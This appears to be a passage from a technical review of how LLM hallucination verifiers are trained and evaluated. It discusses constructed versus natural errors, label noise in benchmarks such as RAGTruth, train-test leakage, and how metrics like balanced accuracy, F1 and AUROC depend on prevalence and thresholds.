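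*Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs* shows the value of this approach, though it tests question-answering models rather than verifiers. Its benchmark, PFaithBench, pairs each of its 3,344 questions with two nearly identical sources, only one of which contains the answer. A model succeeds only if it answers when given that source and abstains when given the other. For questions that need several passages, the researchers replaced one of the necessary passages. For the others, a language model removed or blurred the key information, and two students checked the results and rejected more than a fifth of them.

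In one experiment, the team trained models on answerable and unanswerable examples that came from different datasets. In one such training set, every question that needed several passages was answerable and every single-passage question was unanswerable. Another training set included two versions of the source for each question, one that made it answerable and one that didn't. The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B made the right choice on both versions.

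| Training examples | Several passages | Single passage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.7% | 49.9% |
| Only multi-passage questions answerable | 34.2% | 37.1% |
| Only single-passage questions answerable | 2.7% | 16.0% |
| Both sources for every question | 71.5% | 79.1% |

After training in which only single-passage questions had answers, the model abstained on 95.6% of the answerable multi-passage questions and answered 83.2% of the unanswerable single-passage ones. It had evidently learned to recognise the type of question. No class ratio can correct this, because the type of question predicts the label. Qwen3-4B was less affected. Even with mismatched data, its score on multi-passage questions rose from 44.1% to between 56% and 58%, and with the paired sources it reached 68.8%.

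Editing the source can leave traces too. If a language model rewrites the source whenever it removes the evidence, a verifier could learn to recognise rewritten passages. Deleting clause 14 of a contract might leave a jump from clause 13 to clause 15. Such traces are probably harder to exploit in a long document, where the edited passage is a small part of the text. The four-way design with two claims and two contracts removes both shortcuts if each claim is labelled correctly against each contract. Natural revisions such as those in VitaminC also help, because people made them for reasons unrelated to the dataset.

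### Training the generator and the detector together

A fixed procedure for making errors has another weakness. Once a verifier can catch all the errors, further training teaches it little. Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Self-Play*, deal with this by training the model that writes the hallucinations as well. The generator and the detector start from the same small model and take turns:

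1. The detector learns the basics from human-labelled answers in RAGTruth.
2. The generator writes false answers to questions about a document, and the detector judges each one ten times. Reinforcement learning rewards the generator for errors that the detector catches only sometimes.
3. The improved generator writes new false answers. The original model writes faithful ones, so that the training set is balanced.
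4. Reinforcement learning trains the detector on this set, with a reward of 1 for each correct verdict, and the process repeats.

The generator's reward for an error is one minus the share of attempts in which the detector catches it, so an error caught in three of ten attempts gets a reward of 0.7. An error that the detector never catches gets a reward of zero, because it may be too hard to learn from or not an error at all.

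Under this reward, even a perfectly faithful answer earns 0.9 if the detector mistakenly flags it once in ten attempts. The team therefore rewards a response only if it omits the correct answer or names something that appears in neither the question nor the source. The team also penalises refusals and empty answers, because the generator had learned to produce them. Without the two conditions, none of the ten examples checked by hand was a real hallucination, compared with nine when the conditions were applied.

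However, the conditions limit the kinds of error the detector is exposed to. They exclude the kind of error in the contract answer. An answer that gives the right notice period and then invents a refund would earn no reward, because it contains the correct answer and names nothing new.

On RAGTruth's natural errors, one round of self-play raised the average F1 of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen detector from 78.9 to 80.5 and of a Llama detector from 77.3 to 78.4. A version that reasons before giving its verdict improved more. It reached an F1 of 70.1 with ordinary reinforcement learning on RAGTruth's labels and 74.3 with three rounds of self-play, about equal to GPT-4o's 74.5. The gain came from recall, which rose from 63.1% to 72.4%, while precision fell from 79.6% to 77.2%. The largest improvement was on data-to-text writing, even though the self-play data contained only answers to questions.

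Yang, Liang and colleagues also tested a generator that never improved, with the same total amount of training for the detector. The scores are macro F1 averaged over the datasets in LLM-AggreFact:

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator improves | 82.5 | 83.8 | 84.4 |
| Generator stays fixed | 82.5 | 83.3 | 73.6 |

The fixed generator was nearly as useful at first and harmful after that. The detector may have first learned to find errors and then learned patterns specific to that generator, but the experiment doesn't establish this. It used a single 4-billion-parameter model, and reinforcement learning can also go wrong for other reasons when the examples become too easy.

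### How well artificial errors prepare a verifier for natural ones

Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, divide benchmarks into those with natural errors, those with constructed errors and a middle group with errors elicited under special conditions. PsiloQA belongs in the middle group because its errors come from models answering without a source. These are real model mistakes, but a verifier trained on them still flags too much text as hallucinated on other data. Even real mistakes can therefore be unrepresentative of the errors a verifier will encounter in use.

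*Osiris* (Shan, Bauer and Manning, 2025) gives a clear example of poor transfer from a balanced set. Its dataset starts with questions that require facts from several paragraphs. GPT-4o then replaced correct answers with plausible wrong ones, often taken from the same source. One question asks which orchestra worked with the band that recorded "Creeping Death". The band is Metallica, and the correct answer, the San Francisco Symphony, was changed to the Berlin Philharmonic, which the source links to the Scorpions. Because the wrong name appears in the source, a verifier can't reject the answer by checking only whether the name is there. The dataset has 39,876 examples, 49.5% of which contain hallucinations.

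Training on this set raised a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's recall on RAGTruth from 66.4% to 93.8%, above GPT-4o's 71.0%, but lowered its precision from 40.2% to 36.6%. If Shan and colleagues used the standard test set, in which 35% of responses contain a hallucination, the model flagged about 90% of all responses, including 87% of those without a hallucination. Its F1 was 0.527, compared with the 0.518 that flagging every response would score on that test set.

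A likely cause is that the training answers were short and either entirely right or entirely wrong, while RAGTruth's responses are paragraphs full of details and paraphrases, so the verifier was trained on few long, correct answers. The class ratio can't be the cause, since the training set was balanced.

Transfer worked better in *HalluPeer* (2026), which concerns false statements in reviews of scientific papers. Its detectors were trained only on errors that one language model had inserted into reviews. When two other models inserted the errors, F1 on the basic detection task changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average, so the detectors hadn't just learned one model's style. But the instructions and the types of error stayed the same, so any traces they left in the text would have remained.

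The more important test used 1,161 real reviews from a later conference, in which annotators had found 20 genuine hallucinations. The best detector caught all 20, with a false-positive rate of 22.1%. If both figures count whole reviews, it wrongly flagged about 252 sound ones, and only about 7% of its flags were right. A conference could use it to cut the number of reviews to check by hand from 1,161 to about 272, but a flag would be poor grounds for accusing a reviewer of making something up.

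## Checks on benchmark labels and data splits

*HalluPeer*'s detector flagged about 252 reviews that annotators considered sound. Some of those flags may have been right, because the annotators may have missed some hallucinations. The same doubt applies to any score on natural errors. Several teams have rechecked the labels of popular benchmarks and found that annotators had both missed unsupported text and flagged sound text.

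### Labels that language models dispute

Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, pooled 1,749 claims from 14 datasets, including RAGTruth, with nearly equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. Checking one claim took about four minutes, so they used language models to choose which labels to review:

1. GPT-4o, o3-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 405B judged every claim and gave their reasons. For 40% of the claims, at least one model disagreed with the label.
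2. Three further model-based checks asked whether the reasoning covered every important part of the claim, whether it fitted the verdict, and whether each step was sound. Only 344 claims passed all three.
3. Two of the paper's authors read each of these claims and decided whether the model's reasoning was correct and whether the case was debatable.

They concluded that 117 labels (6.7%) were wrong and 159 (9.1%) were ambiguous. In the other 68 cases they reviewed, the models were wrong. These rates are minimums for the pooled set, because nobody reviewed the remaining 1,405 claims. The rates don't apply to the original datasets, because the team had already discarded about 42% of the examples, whose claims a language model judged unclear or impossible to verify on their own.

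The two readers initially agreed on only 52.4% of the claims. One claim counts as supported only if the reader knows that "United" and "the Red Devils" are the same football club. Korman and colleagues described this dependence on the reader, which makes a single correct label hard to defend.

The table shows macro F1 in percent for the top five verifiers, with their ranks in brackets. The middle column shows scores on the corrected labels, excluding the ambiguous claims.

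| Verifier | Original labels | Corrected labels | Ambiguous claims only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1) | 86.0 (1) | 26.7 |
| MiniCheck, 7 billion parameters | 73.4 (2) | 81.2 (5) | 30.9 |
| o1 | 72.7 (3) | 85.4 (2) | 9.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 70.8 (4) | 82.9 (3) | 8.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, trained on DeepSeek R1's reasoning | 69.7 (5) | 81.7 (4) | 11.1 |

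MiniCheck fell in the ranking partly because of how the team found the bad labels. The team reviewed a claim only if a large language model's answer contradicted its label and came with a good argument. The last column therefore consists of claims that models like o1 tend to label differently, which is why o1 scored far below random guessing there. Removing those claims was bound to help such models more than MiniCheck, and nobody reviewed the claims where only MiniCheck's answer contradicted the label. The team left the four models that chose the claims out of the ranking, but o1 is closely related to o3-mini. The rankings clearly depend on the labels, but the corrected order isn't necessarily the true one.

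Most of the corrections changed "unsupported" to "supported". Even after the team removed ambiguous claims, the number of supported claims rose from 872 to 897, while the number of unsupported claims fell from 869 to 693. So in these datasets, a verifier that correctly accepted a claim was often marked wrong.

Some disagreements also reflect labelling conventions. When Seo, Han and colleagues added nine worked examples to the prompt, o1's score on the corrected labels rose from 85.4 to 88.7. They suspect instructions alone can't cover all the edge cases.

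### Errors that RAGTruth's annotators missed

Re-annotations of RAGTruth found the opposite problem. One of them, RAGTruth++, covers the 408 responses on which LettuceDetect's recall fell to 23.3%. Two annotators worked independently, and according to Yu and colleagues, the number of marked spans in those responses rose from 86 to 865.

Yu and colleagues then re-annotated the whole test portion, which has 2,675 responses in their version. A language model disagreed with the original annotation of 1,546 responses, and two authors reviewed each of these. They also checked 70 responses on which the model and the original annotators agreed, and found more than 98% of those labels correct.

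The review added 3,540 spans. It also marked errors in 676 responses where the original annotators had found none, which is almost two in five of the responses they had left unmarked. By the team's count, there are now 1.68 times as many faulty responses and 3.1 times as many spans as before. The share of test responses with a marked error has risen from about 35% to nearly 60%.

Many of the additions are small. One source says an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the response says "100 passengers and 5 crew". Another response changes a plaintiff's name from "Joe Doe" to "John Doe". The largest group, 39% of the new spans, is unsupported generalisations. In one, the source says that Turkey is the easiest place to enter Syria from, and the response calls it a common route. A lenient reader might accept that, so some of the increase comes from a stricter standard rather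 than carelessness in the original work.

There is reason to be cautious about the size of the increase. Seo, Han and colleagues had 100 RAGTruth claims in their pool, half of them labelled unsupported. After their review, 50 were supported, 43 were unsupported and 7 were ambiguous, which gives no sign of widespread missed errors. However, the sample is small, and they set debatable cases aside, while Yu and colleagues settled nearly all of them by discussion. Seo, Han and colleagues also counted individual claims, while Yu and colleagues counted whole responses, and one missed detail makes a response faulty even if all its other claims are sound.

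Under the new labels, Yu and colleagues measured LettuceDetect's precision on whole responses at 90.7% and its recall at 54.5%, compared with 80.4% and 78.1% on the original test set. If LettuceDetect flagged the same responses both times, about half of its apparent false alarms were real errors, and it missed far more errors than the original labels indicated.

### Marked text that may be sound

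*SHAM-Bench* examined the spans that its best prompted detector, GPT-5-mini with reasoning, failed to find. Of 10,066 spans that people had marked as unsupported, the detector's own spans overlapped with 7,542 and missed 2,524 entirely. GPT-5.4 then sorted the missed spans by cause:

| Cause | Share of missed spans |
|---|---|
| Labelling error | 64% |
| Overgeneralisation | 14% |
| Unsupported detail | 11% |
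| Misattribution | 7% |
| Subjective language | 3% |

"Labelling errors" here are spans that the annotators should not have marked, because the source supports them, they are fair paraphrases, or they are leftovers such as sentence fragments and duplicates. If GPT-5.4 is right, about 1,600 of the spans don't belong in the benchmark, and removing them would raise the share of spans the detector finds from 75% to 89%.

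But no person checked GPT-5.4's verdicts, and *SHAM-Bench* calls the proportions approximate. Both models come from OpenAI and may miss the same errors, in which case GPT-5.4 would label as sound the errors that GPT-5-mini overlooks. The analysis also covered only spans that people had marked, so it couldn't find errors they had missed. It doesn't contradict the findings on RAGTruth, since the same annotators can miss some errors and mark some sound text.

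### How missing labels change a verifier's score

Suppose 200 of 1,000 claims are unsupported, but annotators label only 100 of them as unsupported. A careful verifier flags 90 of the labelled errors, 90 of the unlabelled errors and 20 supported claims. An over-accepting verifier flags 90 labelled errors, 10 unlabelled errors and 5 supported claims.

| Verifier | Measured precision | Measured recall | Measured F1 | True precision | True recall | True F1 |
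|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 45% | 90% | 0.60 | 90% | 90% | 0.90 |
| Over-accepting | 86% | 90% | 0.88 | 95% | 50% | 0.66 |

The benchmark wrongly ranks the over-accepting verifier above the better one because the over-accepting verifier misses the same errors as the annotators. LettuceDetect, which was trained on RAGTruth's labels, probably learned to miss such errors too. *SOPO* reports that RL4HS, also trained on those labels, outperforms proprietary models. Some of that lead may come from learning which errors RAGTruth's annotators overlook.

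In the paper that introduced RL4HS, GPT-5 has a precision of 30.0% and a recall of 71.2% on RAGTruth, so most of the text it flags isn't marked as an error in the old labels. This doesn't show that GPT-5 flags too much, because the new labels contain 3.1 times as many spans as the old ones. If the added spans are about as long as the original ones, a careful verifier that marked every error in the new labels, and nothing else, would have a precision of only 1/3.1, or 32%, against the old labels, which is close to GPT-5's.

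It doesn't rule out errors by GPT-5 either, because marking too much text also lowers precision. *SHAM-Bench* found that when GPT-5-mini marked too much text around an error, its spans were on average 23 words longer than the annotators'. If a verifier marks an annotator's five words plus 23 more, its precision on that error is 18%. Even on the re-annotated data, RT4CHART's span precision was only 39.9%, which Yu and colleagues attribute to its tendency to mark nearly whole sentences.

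Scoring whole responses is a cleaner test because span boundaries don't matter. In the experiment by Niu and colleagues, GPT-4-turbo flagged about 1,045 responses that the annotators considered clean, which gave it a precision of 46.9%. If those include all 676 responses that only the new labels mark as faulty, its precision was about 81%. If it flagged those 676 no more often than other supposedly clean responses, its precision was about 67%. Even in the better case, it flagged about a third of the responses that are still clean under the new labels. Errors that the annotators missed explain much of GPT-4-turbo's apparent over-flagging, but not all of it. The same is plausible for GPT-5, though nobody seems to have scored it on the new labels.

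### Disagreement over borderline cases

Some uncertainty would remain even with better annotators. In *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2025), 11 people, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, labelled 750 summaries by ten language models. Besides "consistent" and "unwanted", they could label a passage "benign" if it was clearly unsupported but a reader would accept it from general knowledge or logic, or "questionable" if people might disagree about whether it was a hallucination.

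The team measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.749 with two categories, consistent and unwanted. It fell to 0.679 with "benign" as a third category, and to 0.582 when the third category was "questionable" and benign summaries counted as consistent. The annotators had discussed their differences before these values were calculated. When they worked alone, alpha was as low as 0 in some cases.

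How borderline text is labeled changes which models appear reliable. Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for third-best of the ten models, with a rate of 48%, when only unwanted hallucinations counted. It dropped to seventh, at 83%, when questionable and benign ones counted too, because it often added background knowledge. RAGTruth's strict rule on unmentioned details would put it closer to seventh.

Most verifiers scored close to 50% balanced accuracy on FaithBench, and the best reached 62%. These scores are a poor guide to the verifiers' ordinary performance, because Bao and colleagues chose passages for which five popular detectors often disagreed about the summaries. When the detectors split three to two on a summary, two or three of them are right, so their average accuracy on it is 40% or 60%. The passages are also short, with half of them between 106 and 380 words.

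### Trivia+ and the effect of noisy labels

Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, set out seven criteria for a good benchmark:

- The hallucinations are natural, not written on request.
- People have verified the test labels.
- The tasks involve long sources.
- The training labels include a version with realistic mistakes.
- Both contradicted and baseless claims occur.
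- Several language models wrote the answers.
- The sources cover several domains.

None of the 23 earlier benchmarks examined met all seven criteria. The fourth matters because developers often train on cheap labels from a language model or a few annotators, and they need to know how much this hurts performance.

Their own benchmark, Trivia+, contains 3,224 answers that three models gave to questions from five existing datasets. Of these answers, 35% are unsupported. The average source has 9,300 characters, and the longest has 94,000, about as many as the 30-page contract. To find enough hallucinations, the team kept questions for which the largest model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. This filter may leave out subtle errors, though detectors did about equally well at different levels of overlap.

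Eighteen annotators labelled the answers sentence by sentence. After two rounds of training, each was right only about 77% of the time, and when two agreed, they were right 89% of the time. For the first third of the data, two people labelled each sentence, with two more added if they disagreed and another two if there was still no clear majority. The team then used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's error rate from the pattern of agreement, dropped the least reliable annotators, and collected three votes on each remaining item. If there were only two possible labels and mistakes were independent, a majority of three annotators with 77% accuracy would be right about 87% of the time, so even these labels presumably contain a fair number of errors.

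The release includes four noisy versions of the labels. The first comes from a language model. The second copies the dissenting votes of particular annotators, to simulate annotators whose misunderstanding of the task went unnoticed. The third uses dissenting votes picked at random from all annotators, and the fourth flips labels at random. The team set the noise at 15%, but also reports that the language model's labels were only 74.9% accurate.

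The table shows F1 scores from two experiments. In one, the team fine-tuned a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters on each set of labels and tested it on the clean labels. In the other, the team scored a single verifier, a language model with three examples in its prompt, against each set of labels.

| Labels | Fine-tuned model, trained on these labels | Prompted model, scored against these labels |
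|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.663 | 0.692 |
| From a language model | 0.643 | 0.929 |
| Dissenting annotators | 0.638 | 0.682 |
| Random dissenting votes | 0.632 | 0.636 |
| Random flips | 0.631 | 0.613 |

Noise in the training labels lowered F1 by two to three points. The paper's introduction states that noise concentrated on particular examples does significant damage, unlike random noise, but its experiment found no significant difference between the two types. The damage may be larger than measured, because the team chose the fine-tuned model's threshold that maximised F1 on the test set.

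Noise in the test labels mattered much more. The prompted verifier's F1 rose from 0.692 to 0.929 when the labels came from a language model. The labelling model apparently used the same basic prompt as the verifier, so the higher score mostly measures agreement between two very similar systems. Using a language model to label a test set, or to excuse a detector's mistakes as *SHAM-Bench* did, carries the same risk.

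The fine-tuned model's F1 fell from 0.725 for sources under 1,000 characters to 0.504 for those over 5,000, while that of a judge prompted without examples fell from 0.712 to 0.621. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues suspect that long sources also caused many of the annotators' mistakes, so part of the decline could come from wrong labels.

### Answers about one source in training and test data

A score can mislead even when all the labels are correct. Suppose six models answer a question about the contract, and five of the answers go into the training data and the sixth into the test data. If annotators marked the promise of a refund as unsupported in three of the training answers, a verifier can learn that refunds are unsupported in this contract. It can then flag the same promise in the sixth answer without searching the thirty pages. This problem, called leakage, makes a verifier seem better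 at checking new documents than it is.

Leakage is hard to avoid when a developer assigns individual answers to the training and test sets at random. If each source has six answers and each answer has an 80% chance of going into training, a test answer has only a 0.2⁵ chance, or about 1 in 3,000, that none of the other five answers from its source is in the training data. Developers can prevent this by putting all the answers from a source in the same set. Niu and colleagues did this in effect for RAGTruth's test set by drawing 450 inputs at random and taking all six responses to each. Splitting the remaining 15,090 responses at random to get validation data would bring the problem back.

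Bouke (2026), in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content*, kept each source on one side of the split when comparing verifiers on three benchmarks. His own detector doesn't need labelled examples to produce its score. A language model reads a finished answer twice, with and without the source, and the detector measures how much more probable the source makes each sentence:

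gap = average over tokens of [log p(token, given the source) − log p(token, without it)]

If the model gives "30" a probability of 0.90 with the contract and 0.30 without it, that token contributes ln 3, or 1.1. If the words about a refund are equally probable either way, they contribute zero, and the detector treats the sentence as suspect because its average is low. The detector can also remove one chunk of the source at a time to suggest which passage a sentence relies on. Three annotators judged that the suggested passage at least partly supported 82.5% of 120 sound sentences.

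The table gives AUROC for ranking unsupported sentences above supported ones. TofuEval consists of meeting summaries, and RAGBench consists of short answers to questions. The rows for MiniCheck and AlignScore show the better score from two ways of feeding them the source.

| Detector | RAGTruth | TofuEval | RAGBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap alone | 0.745 | 0.700 | 0.603 |
| Gap, related features and a small trained classifier | 0.773 | 0.711 | 0.634 |
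| AlignScore | 0.791 | 0.783 | 0.650 |
| MiniCheck | 0.831 | 0.788 | 0.647 |
| Prompted judge, 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 0.881 | 0.714 |

The training-free detector's main advantage is that it needs little computation. With a scoring model of 1.5 billion parameters, it scored 0.717 on RAGTruth using about one forty-seventh of the judge's computation. But MiniCheck, reading the whole source, scored 0.831 using about one twenty-eighth, so it is the better trade-off for anyone who can use a trained verifier. The detector's gap also measures how much a sentence depends on the source, not whether the source supports it. If a contract sets a notice period of thirty days, a model might guess that common figure without the contract, and the correct sentence would then look suspect.

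Bouke didn't repeat the comparison with a random split, so it doesn't measure how much leakage inflates scores. His RAGTruth sample has only one response per source, so the split could prevent leakage only between sentences of the same answer. The split matters more for TofuEval, where 884 summaries cover just 50 meetings. He left out LettuceDetect because its training data included RAGTruth, but the other verifiers may also have been trained on benchmark data, which no split can correct.

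The experiment is also a weak guide to long documents. Bouke capped every source at 1,800 tokens, less than a tenth of the contract's length. This hardly affected RAGTruth, but it shortened the sources in nearly a quarter of the RAGBench cases, one of them to about 12% of its original length. The missing text may explain why the detectors ranked some "unsupported" sentences there correctly and some supported ones badly.

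## How to score a verifier

Even with correct labels and a clean split, a verifier's score can be misleading, because some common scores reward a verifier that checks nothing. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims about contracts are supported. A verifier that always answers "supported" is 90% accurate but catches none of the 100 unsupported claims. Another verifier catches 80 of the unsupported claims and falsely flags 90 of the supported ones, so its accuracy is 89%.

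| Score | Always "supported" | Catches 80%, falsely flags 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 89% |
| F1 on supported claims | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| F1 on unsupported claims | 0 | 0.59 |
| Macro F1 | 0.47 | 0.76 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 85% |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.56 |

By accuracy and by F1 on supported claims, the verifier that does nothing is the better one.

### What each score leaves out

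Balanced accuracy averages the recall on each class, so a verifier scores 50% if it accepts every claim or rejects every claim. A score near 50% therefore doesn't show what went wrong. Metropolitansky and Larson tested an entailment method called INFUSE on claims drawn from a large collection of news articles. It rejected every unsupported claim but accepted only 0.3% of the supported ones. Its balanced accuracy was 50.1%, almost the same as the 50% it would have scored by accepting every claim.

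Two verifiers with the same high score can also make very different errors, a problem that *Verify with Caution* (2025) raises. Hobbs and Hinson's *GauntletScore* (2026) provides an example. Their system, which their company sells, puts each claim to two or three commercial models and combines the answers by a fixed rule. On the RAGTruth part of LLM-AggreFact, its balanced accuracy was 87.8%, and one of its component models scored 87.9% alone. But the full system caught 90.8% of unsupported claims and passed 84.9% of supported ones, while the single model caught 83.3% and passed 92.5%. Given the dataset's class counts, the full system caught about 95 more unsupported claims but wrongly flagged about 1,150 more supported ones. Roughly 34% of its flags were right, compared with 48% for the single model.

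They tie because balanced accuracy divides the number of errors in each class by the size of that class. This test has 15,102 supported claims and 1,269 unsupported ones, so missing one unsupported claim counts as much as 12 false alarms. In another part of LLM-AggreFact, where unsupported claims outnumber supported ones by three to one, missing an unsupported claim counts a third as much as a false alarm. Nobody chose these weights, which follow from the class ratio of each dataset.

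Macro F1, the plain average of the F1 scores for the two classes, uses precision as well as recall, so when errors are rare, false alarms usually lower it more than they lower balanced accuracy. The two scores can therefore rank the same systems differently. On the book summaries that Metropolitansky and Larson used, VeriTrail's balanced accuracy was 84.6% with q = 1 and 83.6% with q = 3, but its macro F1 was 74.0% and 84.5%, respectively. Their percentages imply that q = 1 caught 15 more errors but raised about 83 more false alarms. Whether q = 1 is the better choice depends on how much harm a missed error does, which neither score takes into account.

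The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation between verdicts and labels when both are coded as 0 or 1. With "unsupported" as the positive class, it is:

(caught × passed − falsely flagged × missed) / √(all flagged × all unsupported × all supported × all accepted)

"Passed" counts only the supported claims that the verifier accepted. The score runs from −1 to 1, and guessing scores 0. If a verifier gives every claim the same verdict, the formula is 0/0, which most software reports as 0. A high score requires good results on both classes, but a middling score doesn't show whether the verifier flags too much or too little. Like macro F1, the score changes with prevalence, so comparing scores across datasets can mislead.

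### Scores without a threshold

All of these scores depend on the threshold at which the verifier flags a claim. The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) covers every threshold. The curve plots the share of unsupported claims caught against the share of supported claims falsely flagged as the threshold falls. The area under it measures how well the verifier ranks unsupported claims above supported ones, and guessing gives 0.5. Guessing gives an area under the precision-recall curve equal to the share of unsupported claims in the test set.

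Gupta and Buscaldi report both areas for their detector of first and later tokens in unsupported spans. The detector uses a language model's internal signals instead of comparing the answer with a source, but the scoring problem is the same.

| Token to detect | Prevalence | AUROC | Precision-recall area |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token of a span | 2.4% | 0.895 | 0.362 |
| Later token of a span | 26.6% | 0.735 | 0.446 |

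A precision-recall area means little without its floor. The detector is much better at ranking first tokens than later ones, even though its precision-recall area is lower for first tokens. The area for first tokens is 0.362, fifteen times the floor of 0.024, while the area for later tokens is 0.446, less than twice the floor of 0.266.

AUROC has the opposite weakness, because a value of 0.895 makes the detector look closer to ready for use than it is. Its verdicts on first tokens had a precision of 0.54 and a recall of 0.23. The test set has 265 first tokens among 10,985 tokens, so the detector found about 61 of them and raised about 52 false alarms. The ROC curve counts those false alarms as a share of all the remaining tokens, which is only 0.5%, but they make up nearly half of the flags a user sees.

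The two areas can also rank detectors differently. A simpler network had a slightly higher AUROC (0.900) but a lower precision-recall area (0.330). These differences are small and come from a single training run.

Neither area can be computed for a verifier that outputs only a list of spans, because such a verifier gives no scores to rank. That is one reason *SHAM-Bench* uses F1. Both areas also average over many thresholds, including ones nobody would use, so a developer still has to choose a threshold and report the verifier's performance at it.

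### One verifier at three prevalences

Precision depends on a verifier's recall, its false-alarm rate and the prevalence of unsupported claims:

precision = recall × prevalence / [recall × prevalence + false-alarm rate × (1 − prevalence)]

The table applies this to the verifier that catches 80% of unsupported claims and falsely flags 10% of supported ones. Each row has 1,000 claims.

| Prevalence | Caught | False alarms | Precision | F1 on unsupported claims | Matthews correlation | Balanced accuracy |
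|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 50 | 89% | 0.84 | 0.70 | 85% |
| 10% | 80 | 90 | 47% | 0.59 | 0.56 | 85% |
| 2% | 16 | 98 | 14% | 0.24 | 0.31 | 85% |

The verifier is equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones in every row. A test with equal numbers of each measures that ability accurately because it includes enough unsupported claims. But it leaves out most of the supported claims that could be falsely flagged in real use, so it understates the share of users' flags that are wrong. At 2% prevalence there are 49 supported claims for every unsupported one, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false flags than correct ones. For half its flags to be correct at that prevalence, this verifier would have to cut its false-alarm rate from 10% to 1.6%.

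HalluGuard, a real verifier, has almost the same error rates. On RAGTruth claims, Bergeron and colleagues report that it caught 984 unsupported claims, missed 282, falsely flagged 1,396 supported claims and passed the other 13,649. Its balanced accuracy is 84%, but only 41% of its flags are correct, because just 7.8% of the claims are unsupported.

The prevalence of hallucinations in use depends heavily on which model writes the answers. Hobbs and Hinson cite an October 2026 table from Vectara in which the newest models from four large developers hallucinated in 6.5% to 19.2% of summaries. If a verifier judged whole summaries with the error rates in the table above, its precision would be 36% at a prevalence of 6.5% and 66% at 19.2%.

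*Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) gives a cleaner comparison on one set of trivia questions, though it measures whether answers are correct, not whether a source supports them. Llama models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters gave about 3.3 and 12.2 correct answers for each wrong one, so the prevalence of wrong answers was 23% for the smaller model and 8% for the larger. The same verifier's precision would fall from 71% to 40%, so a company that switched to the larger model would see fewer errors but have less reason to trust each flag.

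These projections assume that the verifier's error rates stay the same, and they are sensitive to small errors in the estimated false-alarm rate. A test with 500 supported claims measures a 10% false-alarm rate to within about 2.6 points either way, so at 2% prevalence the true precision could be anywhere from 11% to 18%.

Counting flags is a poor way to find out the prevalence. With 2% of claims unsupported, this verifier flags 11.4% of them. A developer can work backwards:

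prevalence = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (recall − false-alarm rate)

This gives (0.114 − 0.10) / (0.80 − 0.10) = 0.02, or 2%. But if the false-alarm rate is really 9%, the formula gives 3.4%. Labelling a random sample of answers by hand is safer.

### Which class counts as positive

Researchers disagree about which class to count as positive when scoring a verifier. Bergeron and colleagues treat "hallucinated" as positive, so HalluGuard's true-positive rate of 77.7% is the share of hallucinated claims it caught. Hobbs and Hinson treat "supported" as positive, so their system's true-positive rate of 84.9% on RAGTruth is the share of supported claims it accepted. The two rates therefore can't be compared directly.

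The choice of positive class affects precision, recall, F1 and the area under the precision-recall curve, sometimes greatly. It doesn't affect balanced accuracy, macro F1, the Matthews correlation or AUROC. HalluGuard's F1 on RAGTruth is 0.54 if "unsupported" is the positive class and 0.94 if "supported" is. The gap is wider for GPT-4.1 Mini, which was given whole books in tests by Metropolitansky and Larson. It correctly labelled 98.7% of supported claims but only 17.7% of unsupported ones, so its F1 is 0.28 if "unsupported" is the positive class and 0.93 if "supported" is.

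Verifiers don't always give a usable verdict, and researchers count the failures differently. Hobbs and Hinson's system refused to judge seven claims, which they counted as flagged. Metropolitansky and Larson excluded claims that a method marked as inconclusive, which made up 4% of claims in one dataset and 8% in the other. Bergeron and colleagues count a reply in the wrong format as an error, which probably explains why a very small model had a balanced accuracy of 35%, well below what guessing would score.

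### Tuned and fixed thresholds

*SummaC* (2021) ranks verifiers by balanced accuracy averaged over six sets of summaries. According to *MiniCheck*, *SummaC* and many later papers chose a separate threshold for each dataset, using labelled validation examples from that dataset. LLM-AggreFact, the benchmark *MiniCheck* introduced, instead requires a single threshold for all datasets, set at the midpoint of the verifier's score range, which is 0.5 for most verifiers. The aim is to test whether a verifier works on a new task without labelled examples.

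The choice between a fixed and a tuned threshold matters when the training data is skewed. A bias toward "supported" lowers a verifier's score at a fixed threshold of 0.5, but tuning the threshold can hide that bias completely. Anyone studying the effects of the class ratio should therefore report both scores.

*MiniCheck* found that tuning the threshold gave broadly similar results to fixing it, partly because most verifiers return scores close to 0 or 1. Some don't, however. The version of SummaC with a learned layer had the highest balanced accuracy on SummaC's own benchmark, 74.4%. On LLM-AggreFact's original ten datasets, with the fixed threshold, it scored 62.1%, nearly six points below the simpler version that takes the maximum. The datasets also differ, so the threshold may explain only part of that reversal.

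Choosing a threshold on the test set itself is worse, because the score then includes some luck. Metropolitansky and Larson did this for the methods they compared with VeriTrail, trying up to 75 combinations of settings and reporting the best on each dataset. This doesn't weaken their conclusion, because it favoured the other methods. Hobbs and Hinson instead fixed every rule in their own system before they ran the first test claim. It scored 80.1% on the data they had used to develop it and 79.5% on the test set, so using the development data had inflated the first score only slightly.

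### Averaging over datasets

LLM-AggreFact's overall score is the unweighted average of balanced accuracy on its 11 datasets, so a dataset of news summaries with 57 unsupported claims counts as much as RAGTruth, which has 1,269. Changing the verdict on one of those 57 claims moves the overall score by 0.08 points. In November 2026, Hobbs and Hinson's system led the best published verifier by less than that, 0.06 points.

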